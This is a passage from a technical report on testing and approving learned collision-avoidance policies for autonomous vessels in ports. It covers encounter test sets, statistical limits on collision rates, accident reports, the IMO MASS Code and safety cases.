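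Learning only from logged voyages avoids experiments on the water. The difficulty is that the logs contain only what crews or earlier policies did. Algorithms in the Q-learning family, such as the one Paulig and Okhrin use, build on the highest of their estimates for the available actions. Suppose turning left, holding the rudder and turning right are all truly worth 0, but each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The highest of the three is −1 only if all are too low, which happens one time in eight, so its average is

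$$\tfrac{7}{8}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{8}(-1) = 0.75.$$

The algorithm therefore tends to overrate its best option. In a simulator, it can try the overrated action and correct the estimate. When it learns only from logs, it cannot correct the estimate for a turn that no crew made, and crews seldom make dangerous turns. Paulig and Okhrin reduce the bias by training ten sets of estimates and using their disagreement to measure uncertainty. A developer working from logs could use a similar measure to keep the policy close to actions with plenty of data, although Paulig and Okhrin did not test this.

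A safety filter would make exploration on board less dangerous by blocking the worst commands, but it would need a much better model of the vessel than Sim2Sea's mask, which failed to prevent collisions when the policy had no memory. The training data must also record the command the vessel carried out. If the filter replaces a dangerous turn and the algorithm credits the good result to the policy's original command, the policy learns that the dangerous turn was safe.

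Logged voyages are probably most useful for improving the simulator, as Sheltraw and colleagues did with their short runs. The developer can then retrain the policy in the simulator, where its mistakes endanger no ships. Repeating this after every voyage is less promising. Sheltraw and colleagues point out that the repeated version of this method, developed with legged robots, assumes the same task each time and no outside disturbance. Wind and current differ on every voyage, so a program could wrongly attribute the effect of one day's tide to the hull.

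Updates can also cause catastrophic forgetting, and logs from ordinary service make this likely because they contain so few emergencies. Suppose 100 voyages of 500 steps each include one dangerous encounter that lasts 60 steps, or 0.12% of the data. With random batches of 128 steps, the size Paulig and Okhrin use, only about one batch in seven would contain any steps from the encounter, and the rest would adjust the policy only to quiet traffic. A developer can mix simulated emergencies into every batch, but the updated policy would still need new tests and approval before it goes on board.

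## Standard encounter tests and how much a passed test proves

Any new or updated policy needs testing before it goes on board, and the cheapest test is a fixed set of simulated encounters. Developers can use the set to compare systems and check that a software change hasn't broken something that used to work. The results are much weaker evidence of how often a policy would fail in a port.

### The Imazu problems

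The set of test encounters researchers use most often comes from a 1987 doctoral thesis by H. Imazu. *Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles* (2024) divides its 22 cases into four with one target ship, seven with two and eleven with three. *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) lists the starting positions. Nearly every ship starts 6 units from a common meeting point and heads straight for it. A ship that own ship has to overtake starts 4.2 units away, so it must sail at 70% of own ship's speed to arrive at the same time.

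The set hardly tests the stand-on duty. By Lee and colleagues' classification, own ship is the stand-on vessel in only 11 of the 51 pairings with a target, and no target overtakes her. Case 4, in which a single ship crosses from port, is the only one where standing on is own ship's sole duty. Waltz and Okhrin's policy solved it with a large turn to starboard, because the target never gave way. Whether that turn complied with Rule 17 depends on how long own ship first held her course, which can't be determined from a collision count or a passing distance.

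The starting positions are also fixed. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues criticise this in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, because a small change in speed, course or position can completely change how an automated system behaves. They add that several ships are unlikely to converge on one point at the same moment in real life. In the version Lee and colleagues print, case 5 is identical to case 8 and case 15 to case 22, presumably through a misprint, so two studies that each report 22 passes may not have run the same encounters.

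### The 55 DNV situations

Pedersen and colleagues work for DNV, a classification society, which is a body that sets technical standards for ships and certifies them. They designed a larger set of 55 situations using historical traffic, interviews with experienced navigators and an analysis of how the collision rules interact. Own ship can meet another ship head-on, give way or stand on in a crossing, overtake, or be overtaken. The paper prints all 5 single encounters and all 15 possible pairs, and the situations with three target ships follow the same pattern. Counting every combination of one, two or three encounters gives the size of the set:

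$$5 + \binom{6}{2} + \binom{7}{3} = 5 + 15 + 35 = 55.$$

The stand-on duties get as much attention as the give-way duties. The target ships also arrive at different times. In one situation, a crossing ship would reach own ship after 10 minutes and an oncoming ship after 20.

These are still open-water encounters. In the 20 printed situations, the ships start 1.4 to 14 nautical miles apart and 10 to 20 minutes from a collision, whereas the worked crossing in the first section allows 194 seconds. The distance and time in the first of the 20 situations imply that own ship sails at about 20 knots, but the speed limit was between 8 and 12 knots in six of the seven port collisions that Lee and colleagues studied.

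DNV publishes a file format for these cases, *maritime-schema*, in which target ships follow predefined paths and so don't respond to own ship. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a test set-up in which the other ships can run their own avoidance software and can obey, partly obey or ignore the rules.

The 55 situations are meant for rapid "pre-screening". A system that fails any of them needs a software update and another round of tests. Passing them all shows that the system's basic functions work. A companion program, the Ship Traffic Generator, then creates unlimited variations for further tests.

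### The tests at MARIN

The Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN) built a simulation testbed for comparing such systems in an 18-month project for Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency and COMMIT, the Dutch defence ministry's procurement organisation (*Autonomy testbed for USVs*, 2026). The testbed scores safe navigation, compliance with the COLREGs and operational performance. Its scenarios draw on experienced seafarers' judgement and AIS data from two areas. In May 2026, MARIN called it a proof of concept and planned a follow-up project to develop a framework for certification bodies.

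MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* reports that Robosys Automation tested its navigation software on the 55 DNV situations at MARIN. The tests also included fishing vessels, near-shore navigation, randomly generated encounters and dense traffic derived from AIS data. These additions are closer to harbour conditions than the standard set.

MARIN obtained performance scores, but the article doesn't give them or report how many situations the software failed or how close it came to other ships. Despite the headline, the article describes the testbed as one that will be able to validate such systems "once mature". It doesn't say that Robosys trained the software by reinforcement learning. An earlier report on the same software, Flaherty's *AI boosts collision tests*, mentions only algorithms developed with simulation and a digital twin (a detailed computer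 model of a vessel). The test therefore shows that an independent institute can run a broad set of scenarios on a commercial product, but it provides no evidence about the safety of learned policies.

### Encounters rebuilt from real collisions

Lee and colleagues built a test set from 19 collisions in South Korean waters, seven of them in port. They reconstructed the tracks of the two ships in each collision and of other vessels that may have influenced them. They then treated each ship in turn as own ship, which produced 49 scenarios, 20 of them in port. The ships range from an 11 m tug to a 347 m cruise ship, and one collision happened in a current of 4.5 knots.

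Own ship has conflicting duties, giving way to one vessel while standing on for another, in 8 of the 20 port scenarios but only 4 of the 29 open-sea scenarios. Lee and colleagues also report that eight of their open-sea scenarios resemble none of the Imazu problems. That count is doubtful, because the table of Imazu features they print for the comparison largely repeats the rows for their port scenarios.

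The set leaves out fishing vessels, pleasure craft and anchored ships, all of which matter in a harbour. The other ships follow their recorded tracks, so a vessel steered by the policy may turn early and still meet a ship making its last-minute swerve from the original accident. Lee and colleagues present the set as a supplement to ordinary encounters, and in that role it is still the most relevant of the three for a port.

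### What a test should record

Good scenarios are of little use if the test records too little. When Porres and colleagues reviewed 132 papers on ship navigation, 82% defined safety by DCPA or TCPA, and only 48% took the COLREGs into account. A harbour test needs a fuller record:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Contact between hull outlines, with any tow included |
| Near misses | Passes inside a distance set before the test |
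| Passing distance | Gap between the hulls, divided by the length of the longer ship |
| Early and visible action | Time from the first alteration to the closest approach, and the size of that alteration |
| Rule compliance | A separate result for each rule, counting only encounters where it applied |
| Arrival | Share of voyages completed, and the time they took |
| Delay to others | Extra time other vessels need compared with a run without own ship |
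| Interventions | Takeovers by a person and commands changed by a safety filter |

Passing distance has to be judged relative to the size of the ship. Lee and colleagues use a ship domain that, at 10 knots, extends four ship lengths ahead and 2.25 to each side. A vessel passing 100 m abeam is well outside the domain of a 20 m workboat, which extends 45 m to each side, but well inside that of a 100 m ship, which extends 225 m.

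Recording whether a ship acts early and visibly can reveal behaviour that a collision count misses. Waltz and Okhrin also tested their policy in 24 encounters, each with one other ship approaching from a different direction. The policy avoided a collision in all of them, but in two it repeatedly swung the rudder between large angles to port and starboard. They consider this realistic over a voyage of more than an hour, but in a fairway it could leave other crews unsure where the ship was going.

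Compliance with the rules is the hardest item to score. Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, propose numerical scores as a step towards a "road test" for autonomous vessels. But any score depends on numbers that the rules don't supply. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that even "safe distance" has no standard quantitative definition. DNV's default settings treat a ship as head-on up to 5 degrees off the bow, Lee and colleagues use 11.25 degrees, and Patil and colleagues mention earlier studies that used 15. So when another ship is 8 degrees off the port bow, one setting can require a starboard turn and another a steady course. A tester should publish the settings and check whether the score changes when they change by a few degrees.

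Measuring the delay to other vessels requires simulated traffic that slows down and turns in response to the policy. Ships on predefined paths never react, so they are never delayed, and a policy could get a perfect score for delay even if it pushed into every gap and relied on other ships to avoid it.

### How a success rate hides a dangerous policy

Suppose two policies each make 1,000 voyages through the same simulated port. The figures are invented.

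| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 920 | 960 |
| Ran out of time | 79 | 0 |
| Collided | 1 | 40 |
| Arrived, but forced another vessel to swerve | 10 | 300 |

Policy B has the higher success rate, 96% against 92%, but collides 40 times as often. In nearly a third of its successful voyages, it arrived only because another vessel got out of the way.

The average also doesn't show which types of encounter led to collisions. Suppose all 40 occurred in the 50 voyages on which a ferry crossed from starboard. Policy B then collides in 80% of such crossings. In a port where a ferry crosses on half of all voyages, its overall collision rate would be 40% instead of 4%, with the same policy and simulator. Reporting results separately for each type of encounter would reveal the problem.

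### Manoeuvres as mariners see them

Mariners can notice faults that a formula misses, such as a legal turn that alarms the crew of the other ship, but few of their ratings have been published. Nakamura and Okada, in *Development of Automatic Collision Avoidance System and Quantitative Evaluation of the Manoeuvring*, proposed a way to score avoidance manoeuvres numerically and tested their system on a ship in congested waters. They concluded that it was practical as a support system, but they were judging their own work. NYK's press release on the Osaka Bay trial gives no ratings from the operators who evaluated its learned system.

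Lloyd's Register, another classification society, combined measured performance with crew feedback in a trial described in Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation*. An assessor sailed 828 nautical miles on a container ship between Italy, Montenegro and Malta, partly through congested water near ports. The trial measured precision, the share of reported objects that were real, and recall, the share of real objects that the system reported. The system only detects and identifies objects, so the crew had no automated manoeuvres to rate.

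No published study appears to have asked mariners to compare a learned policy's manoeuvres in a harbour with those of human crews. Such a study would be fairly cheap. Pilots in a simulator could watch encounters from the bridge of one ship without knowing whether a person or a policy was steering the other. They could mark when they understood what the other ship was doing and whether they would have taken action themselves. Each pilot should rate the encounters independently, and the results should include their disagreements, since a manoeuvre that half the pilots misread is dangerous even if its average rating is good.

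### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy completes $n$ independent runs without a collision. The 95% upper bound on its collision rate is the rate $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 22 | 12.7% |
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
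| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A policy that collides in a quarter of its voyages could therefore still complete ten runs without a collision. Bounding the collision rate at one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs if none ends in a collision, and about 47,000 if one does. A real vessel with ten encounters a day would need more than eight years to collect 30,000 encounters. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) reports that one month of recorded American coastal traffic, about 30 gigabytes of data, yielded only 49 suitable scenarios. At that rate, 30,000 scenarios would require 51 years of data.

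When some runs fail, the exact 95% interval contains every success rate that the result doesn't contradict. For 27 successes in 30, which would account for Sim2Sea's 90% in port, its limits solve

$$P(X \ge 27 \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 27 \mid p_U) = 0.025,$$

where $X$ is the number of successes in 30 runs. The solutions are 73.5% and 97.9%, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

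These formulas assume independent runs, and test designs often break that assumption. Krasowski and Althoff's policies had no collisions in 6,000 runs when trained and tested with the mask, which would put the upper bound on the collision rate at 0.05%. But the runs came from ten policies in the same 600 encounters. If all ten reacted alike, the 6,000 runs give only as much information as 600, and the bound rises to 0.5%. In a simulator without randomness, repeating an encounter with a fixed policy adds no information.

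### Chosen scenarios and simulator error

Passing all 55 situations in the DNV set does not show that a policy fails in at most 5.3% of encounters. The formula applies only to encounters drawn at random from the traffic the policy will meet, and DNV chose its situations to cover the rules. Being overtaken while meeting another ship head-on counts as much as an ordinary crossing, however rarely it happens. The set is also public, so a developer can tune a policy until it passes all 55, and the passes then show little about how the policy handles situations outside the set.

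Generating the encounters automatically solves only part of this. Bolbot, Gkerekos and Theotokatos (2021), in *Ships traffic encounter scenarios generation using sampling and clustering techniques*, sample a wide range of encounters and select from them. Such sampling finds combinations that nobody would have thought of, but the failure rate in the sample equals the rate in a port only if the encounters occur with the same frequencies. A tester can correct for this by estimating the failure rate $p_i$ for each type of encounter and weighting it by that type's share $w_i$ of local traffic:

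$$p_{\text{port}} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i.$$

The shares can come from AIS data, though these data undercount yachts and small workboats.

An adversarial search such as that of Sitorus and colleagues can't supply these failure rates, because it deliberately collects failures.

More simulated runs can't remove an error in the simulator. Three million runs without a collision would put the upper bound on the collision rate at one in a million for the simulated port. But if one real encounter in 1,000 involves a small boat that the simulator leaves out, and the policy hits a tenth of these boats, the real collision rate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the bound. Another three million collision-free runs would halve the bound but leave the real rate unchanged. Only better measurements of the port, the ship and the sensors can reduce this error.

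### An order of tests

Porres and colleagues describe three levels of test proposed by L. P. Perera. In the first, every ship is simulated. In the second, a real or model own ship sails in restricted waters among simulated ships. In the third, all the ships are real and sail in the open sea. A policy for navigating harbours needs more levels of test, because a port adds banks, local traffic, and crews who must understand what the vessel is doing.

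| Test | What a good result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Imazu and DNV situations | Gross errors in basic encounters | Small variations, harbour conditions |
| Random variations and adversarial search | Common failures, and failures that are easy to find in the simulator | Errors in the simulator |
| Simulation of the particular port, with sensor faults and reacting traffic | Frequent failures in local encounters | Unmodelled forces, vessels and habits |
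| Pilots in a ship-handling simulator | Manoeuvres that other crews misread | Rare encounters |
| Real vessel among virtual ships | Large errors in the ship model and control delays | Detection of real traffic |
| Software running in port while the crew steers | Frequent detection errors and obviously bad commands | How others would react to its manoeuvres |
| Supervised steering in port | Frequent problems with the whole system in real traffic | Rare failures |

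The port simulation should include deliberate sensor faults. *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025) uses a closed-loop traffic simulator, in which own ship's actions change what it meets next, to study how collision avoidance depends on the quality of its sensor input. A developer can use such tests to find the largest position error or delay the policy tolerates, then check on board whether the sensors stay within that limit.

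Virtual ships let testers put a real vessel through dangerous encounters without endangering anyone. Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel tested a collision-avoidance function with a system in which virtual and physical vessels can affect each other (*Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels Integrating Simulation and Physical Vessels*). Sim2Sea's trial also used virtual obstacles. These tests exercise the real engine, rudder and hull, but they don't test whether the policy can detect small craft, such as a kayak, in radar clutter.

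While the crew steers, the software can calculate its own commands without carrying them out, and the developer can compare them with the crew's. A mariner needs to review any disagreements, since the crew isn't always right. After the first large disagreement, the recording shows only what followed from the crew's choice, so the developer has to continue the encounter in the simulator to see what the software's choice would have led to.

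In the supervised trials, operator takeovers can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a vessel has 500 encounters with no collision, but the operator takes over in five of them. Counting only collisions gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the collision rate. If all five would have ended in a collision, the bound is about 2.1%. The developer should replay each takeover in the simulator and count it as a failure unless there is good evidence that the policy would have passed safely.

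Even a long supervised trial will miss rare failures. Pedersen and colleagues expect sea trials and pilot operation to expose the likely ones, but some situations may first occur after 10 or 100 years of service, so *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* concludes that real-life testing alone can't make deployment safe. After any change to the policy, the developer must restart the test sequence. The simulated tests can run again overnight, but the trials on the water need the vessel, crew and port again, so a developer who updates the policy every month may never complete them for the version on board.

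## Vessels in service, accident reports and approval rules

Autonomous vessels already sail among other ships, mostly in supervised demonstrations. Three recent demonstrations took place in or near ports, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether any of the steering was learned. There have also been accidents. The first international code for autonomous ships took effect in July 2026. It sets out what a developer must show before such a ship goes into service, though it was not written specifically for learned steering.

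### Demonstrations in Rotterdam, on the Merwede and in Abu Dhabi

*Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* (The Maritime Executive, June 2026) describes the voyage most like dense harbour work. The Letitia, an inland container vessel, left her berth, sailed through the port and docked at another terminal. Her system detected other vessels and avoided them where necessary. *River Cruise Ship Completes Dock-to-Dock Autonomous Voyage* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes a similar run by the Lumière, a new river cruise ship, on 24 October 2025. Blue Gulf Group tested a small patrol boat in Abu Dhabi in May and August 2026, according to *Abu Dhabi tests autonomous patrol boat in second Saadiyat field trial* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

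| | Letitia | Lumière | Patrol boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 135 m | 135 m | 7 m |
| Water | Amaliahaven to Waalhaven, Rotterdam | About 6 nautical miles of the Merwede river | Near a ferry terminal |
| Traffic | Regular port traffic, no count given | Not described | Pre-approved scenarios, no count given |
| Supervision | Skipper responsible and able to intervene, as stated for the related products | Captain on board | Shore control room, no operator on board |
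| Learned steering | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

None of the three accounts gives passing distances or the number of times a person took over. The Lumière's run is evidence mainly about following a route and docking. Her system held its course in a gale-force crosswind of 34 to 40 knots, but the account describes no encounter with another vessel. The Abu Dhabi trials tested collision avoidance, compliance with the COLREGs and stopping on command, but the results are unpublished. After the Rotterdam voyage, the companies involved planned to build parts of the system into assistance products for skippers. One of these will get collision detection later, so buyers can't yet assume that it does everything the Letitia did.

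These voyages show that sensors, engines and automatic steering can work together on a full-sized vessel. They provide no evidence that reinforcement learning is safe, because a conventional controller that follows a planned path could have made any of them. Even one voyage known to use a learned policy would prove little, because it would include too few encounters with other vessels.

### Accidents and their causes

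None of the accident accounts below identifies the steering program as learned. The accounts are still useful because a learned program would depend on the same radio links, operators and nearby crews.

Jeans, writing for Reuters in August 2025, described two accidents in US Navy tests. In July, a drone boat stalled off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain ended up in the water but was rescued and declined medical attention.

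An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and the two builders declined to comment, so this explanation depends on a single source. The causes also need separate remedies:

- **Software.** A fault may explain why the first boat stopped, but not why the second one hit her. The second boat may have failed to detect her, lacked working collision avoidance, or followed a command that overrode it. The public accounts don't settle which.
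- **Communication.** If a boat never receives a command, or receives it late, even a perfect policy can't steer it safely.
- **People.** The Maritime Executive attributes the sudden acceleration in June to an inadvertent command from a human participant. Better training or a control that asks for confirmation might prevent such a mistake, but a better navigation policy would not.

An incident database can lose these distinctions. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that attributes the accidents to "AI-related malfunctions" and omits human error. Counting causes from such entries would overstate how often the software alone caused an accident.

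Test conditions can also cause an accident. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports that the US Coast Guard afterwards recommended that owners review operators' training and consider a minimum number of observers, especially when a test requires reducing the vessel's safety features. Observers need to watch for craft such as sculls, which are low, narrow and easy to miss.

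Other crews may also overlook an autonomous vessel. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, a confidential report to a British safety programme, describes a collision between a wind-farm boat and a low uncrewed vessel, which sank immediately. The boat's crew were heading into the sun's reflection and did not see the uncrewed vessel. A policy that relies on the other vessel to give way would be especially dangerous in those conditions.

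The case closest to a crowded harbour is CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts*. An uncrewed vessel and her support boat were leaving a fuelling jetty when a large number of sailing vessels entered the harbour and surrounded them, leaving neither with room to manoeuvre safely. Waiting at the jetty until the yachts had passed would probably have helped, but better steering might not have by then. A harbour policy therefore needs a rule for when to leave the berth and a way to avoid other vessels once under way.

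### What missing reports and exposure data prevent

These accounts can't be turned into an accident rate. That would require exposure data, such as the number of hours sailed or vessels met, and a common rule for what to report. The expected number of reports is

$$N = r\,E\,q,$$

where $r$ is the true rate of near misses, $E$ is the exposure and $q$ is the share that operators report. Suppose one company reports all five near misses from 500 hours in port. Another reports only five of its 50 near misses from 5,000 hours. Both have one near miss per 100 hours, but the second looks ten times safer if an assessor divides reports by hours.

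Exposure data are needed to tell whether autonomous vessels collide more often than crewed ones in the same water, and the software version is needed to tell whether an update helped. Collisions can also be miscounted. Riviera reports that Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) is investigating a collision between the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend and the uncrewed X-18 at a North Sea wind farm on 19 September 2025. This may be the collision in the confidential report or a second one.

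Good records would reduce the uncertainty slowly, because accidents are rare. If a fleet had two collisions in 10,000 encounters, the 95% interval for its rate would run from about 0.24 to 7.2 collisions per 10,000. Near misses are more frequent, so their rate could be estimated more precisely if every operator used the same definition.

### What the IMO code requires

The International Maritime Organization adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* at a meeting in London from 13 to 22 May 2026. The code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the size threshold as 500 gross tonnage. The code excludes warships and government ships in non-commercial service, and invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable.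 It therefore doesn't directly cover a passenger ship like the Lumière, a 7 m patrol boat or the Navy's drone boats.

The code's basic standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". It gives no collision rate for that level, so the developer and the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, have to agree on criteria. A harbour policy should be compared with crewed ships of similar size in the same port, because open-ocean collision rates are a poor guide to the risk from crossing ferries.

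The developer's risk assessment must cover hazards across the conditions in which the ship will operate, including events that disable several systems at once. Protection should consist mainly of independent layers, with more layers where the risk is greater. A learned policy and its safety filter are not independent if both rely on the same AIS track, because both could miss a yacht that carries no AIS.

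The **operational envelope** describes what the ship can do and where its limits lie. It must cover the area, traffic, weather, modes of operation and division of tasks between people and software. Each autonomous system should also be able to detect whether it is within its own limits. The code's example of a traffic limit is "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles". This works poorly in a harbour, because a circle of that radius covers about 390 square kilometres and may include ships in basins the vessel will never enter. A limit on moving vessels that could reach the ship within a few minutes would be more useful, but only if its sensors can count vessels without AIS.

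If the ship leaves its envelope, it must enter a predefined fallback state that avoids harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. The developer must assess and test that state. If the ship can't stay in that state, a contingency plan takes over. Stopping in port may be unsafe for the same reasons that it is a poor last resort for a safety filter. The near miss with the yachts raises another difficulty, because heavy traffic can both push a ship outside its envelope and block its route to a safe berth. A developer should test the fallback in traffic above the permitted limit.

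A human master remains responsible in every mode of operation. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Only one master may be responsible at a time, and whoever takes over needs enough time and information to understand the situation. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

The requirement for enough time is hard to meet in a harbour. The ships in the worked crossing collide after 194 seconds. Suppose an operator needs 60 seconds to understand the encounter, and the ship turns as slowly as Waltz and Okhrin's tanker, which takes 84 seconds to turn 21 degrees. The alarm must then come within 50 seconds, while the ships are still about 860 m apart. In practice it must come earlier, because the turn needed to keep clear grows as the ships approach. The MAIB, as quoted in the Nautilus Federation's *MAIB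 urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025), warns that "humans do not make good monitors". The warning was about crews on modern bridges, but an operator who has watched a policy steer correctly for weeks may well be slower to notice a mistake. A safety assessment should measure takeover times with such operators, not with test staff who expect a fault.

The code also calls for software that is transparent and explainable in all its decisions. This could be a serious obstacle for a neural network if every rudder command must come with a reason that a mariner can check. Under the more detailed wording, relevant personnel should understand the technology, and data sources, methods and design documents should be auditable. A developer could meet much of that by giving the assessor the reward function, training scenarios and test results. Flag states will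 have to decide whether this is enough, and they could reasonably disagree.

Simulation can support approval but can't replace full-scale tests. After checking individual systems and any simulation results, the flag state may issue a provisional certificate for trials in a specified area and period, during which the ship needs extra protection. The code also requires logs that allow investigators to reconstruct automated decisions, and these must be kept for at least 30 days. Thirty days is enough to investigate most collisions, but the developer would need to keep the logs much longer to calculate failure rates or compare versions of a policy.

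### When the code becomes binding

The code has applied on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the mandatory version is expected to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032, which is why press reports give both years.

The 2032 date for entry into force is only a target. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

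Before then, governments are supposed to collect evidence in an "experience-building phase". The working group ran out of time to design it in May, so the committee asked for proposals for its next meeting, in December 2026. The work planned for that meeting includes a reporting template and a data repository. The template could fill many of the gaps in the accident record if it covers encounters, operator takeovers and software versions, but it would not solve the exposure problem if it covers only accidents.

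EnterpriseAM reports that Saudi Arabia wants self-navigating ships in its waters by the end of 2027, more than four years before the mandatory code is due to take effect.

### Classification guidance and test permits

Classification societies already have guidelines for autonomous vessels. EMSA, the European Maritime Safety Agency, designed a risk-assessment tool around the documents that Lloyd's Register, DNV GL and ABS ask for in their guidelines. In most of these guidelines, the societies expect a "concept of operations" that describes the phases of a voyage, the operating limits, and which tasks are performed by people and which by software. IACS (2026), a joint position paper by the societies' international association, traces how IMO's working groups developed the same idea for the code.

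Such a document can state where a learned policy may steer and who supervises it, but it can't show that the policy has learned enough. The IMO code has a similar gap. Its software chapter points to IACS requirements for computer-based systems and to general standards for software quality and functional safety, but lists no standard specifically for machine learning. Conventional software checks can confirm that the program loads the right network and responds on time, but not how the network will act when a ferry and a yacht approach together. An assessor of a learned policy therefore has to add the adversarial searches, sensor-fault tests and trials on the water described earlier.

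Permission to test is separate from certification. Abu Dhabi's Department of Municipalities and Transport has issued a manual of requirements for testing autonomous craft, and the emirate tests them in scenarios approved in advance. This is sensible for an early trial because the authority can decide which encounters to attempt and when to stop, but it doesn't provide evidence about unplanned encounters.

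Maritime UK's checklist for operators of uncrewed vessels includes permission from the port, notices to mariners, radio licences, a visit to the launch site, incident procedures and a decision on whether to use a support boat. A port that tests a learned policy could add a traffic limit, a list of permitted manoeuvres and the exact software version. The permit should lapse if any of these changes. Under the IMO code, the flag state issues the provisional certificate, but governments can require additional safety measures in their own waters, so a foreign certificate may not be enough for a vessel to operate in a port.

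### What a safety case would contain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. MAA's *MASSC*, a British manual for military aircraft, divides a safety case into five parts. The same division works for a learned harbour policy, though the contents would differ.

| Part | Contents for a harbour policy |
|---|---|
| Context | Port, traffic and weather limits, vessel, sensors and exact policy version |
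| Hazards managed | Each way the policy could cause harm, the protection against it, and evidence that the protection works |
| Regulatory compliance | Results for each collision rule and local rule, with the numerical settings used |
| Confidence | Test failures, statistical limits, simulator errors and evidence still missing |
| Safety management | Supervision, incident reviews, conditions for suspending service and approval of updates |

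The hazards listed in the safety case should include faults that conventional software may not have. The assessor needs to see the reward formula and tests of whether it rewards waiting or taking risks. The safety case should also identify duties the policy can't perform, such as asking by whistle for room to overtake, and assign them to a person or another system.

The argument has to connect the separate protections. Suppose 2% of encounters become dangerous, the policy mishandles 1% of those, the filter misses 5% of the policy's mistakes, and the operator fails to correct half of what remains. The collision rate is then

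$$0.02 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.000005,$$

or one in 200,000 encounters. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows which number needs the closest attention. The 5% must come from cases in which the policy has already failed. If most of those involve a boat that neither the policy nor the filter can detect, the filter might miss 50% of them. The collision rate would rise to one in 20,000 even though the filter performs just as well in ordinary tests.

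Someone must also decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable. EMSA has proposed criteria for showing that a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost far more than the reduction is worth. For a learned policy, the alternatives considered should include a simpler program with the same filter.

The aviation manual also covers common pitfalls of safety cases, using the Nimrod safety case from Britain as an example. In a safety case for a harbour policy, an obvious pitfall is to collect successful voyages and leave out the failed searches and simulator errors. An independent assessor should have access to the policy and simulator and try to disprove the developer's main claims before the port accepts them.

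### Approving a retrained policy

The IMO code asks operators to re-evaluate the concept of operations when software changes. If a change alters that concept, they must repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. An update that affects the "compatibility, security and stability" of software may also lead to an additional survey. These provisions work well when a ship gets a new sensor or a remote operator takes on a second ship.

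Retraining is harder to classify. The ship may turn differently when a ferry crosses, while its sensors, port and supervision stay the same and the new policy runs without a technical fault. A developer could then argue that the concept of operations hasn't changed. A flag state has grounds to reject that argument because the code requires software to be tested throughout its life. It would be clearer to treat every change to the policy's parameters as a new version that needs approval before it steers. A small change to a network's parameters can alter its choice near a decision boundary, so the size of the change is a poor guide to the risk.

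The amount of testing can still depend on what the developer changed:

| Change | Evidence before the new version steers |
|---|---|
| Display or logging only | Proof that the steering commands remain identical on recorded inputs |
| Retrained policy | All simulated tests, a new adversarial search, trials on the water and a period in port while the crew steers |
| New sensor, engine or hull | The same evidence, plus new measurements of the changed equipment |
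| New port or heavier traffic | A new risk assessment, local tests and a new permit |

An assessor should compare the old and new policies on the same encounters. Suppose the old policy fails in 30 of 30,000 simulated encounters, and the retrained one corrects 22 of those failures but fails in 12 encounters that the old one handled safely. The total falls to 20, but if the 12 new failures all involve ferries leaving a particular berth, the update would make that part of the port more dangerous. The developer should correct the new failures or exclude the berth from the operational envelope.

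A steering policy's service record doesn't automatically apply to a new version. If the old version completed 10,000 independent encounters without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about 0.03% per encounter. If the new version has completed only 100 such encounters, its upper bound is about 3%. The old record can support claims about the hull, radio links and operators, but claims about steering need evidence from the new version.

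A developer could still train new versions often, let them calculate commands without steering the ship, and submit one for approval only when it offered a substantial benefit. The ship should keep the previous approved version available and record which version produced each command. A policy that keeps learning during a voyage would not fit this process.
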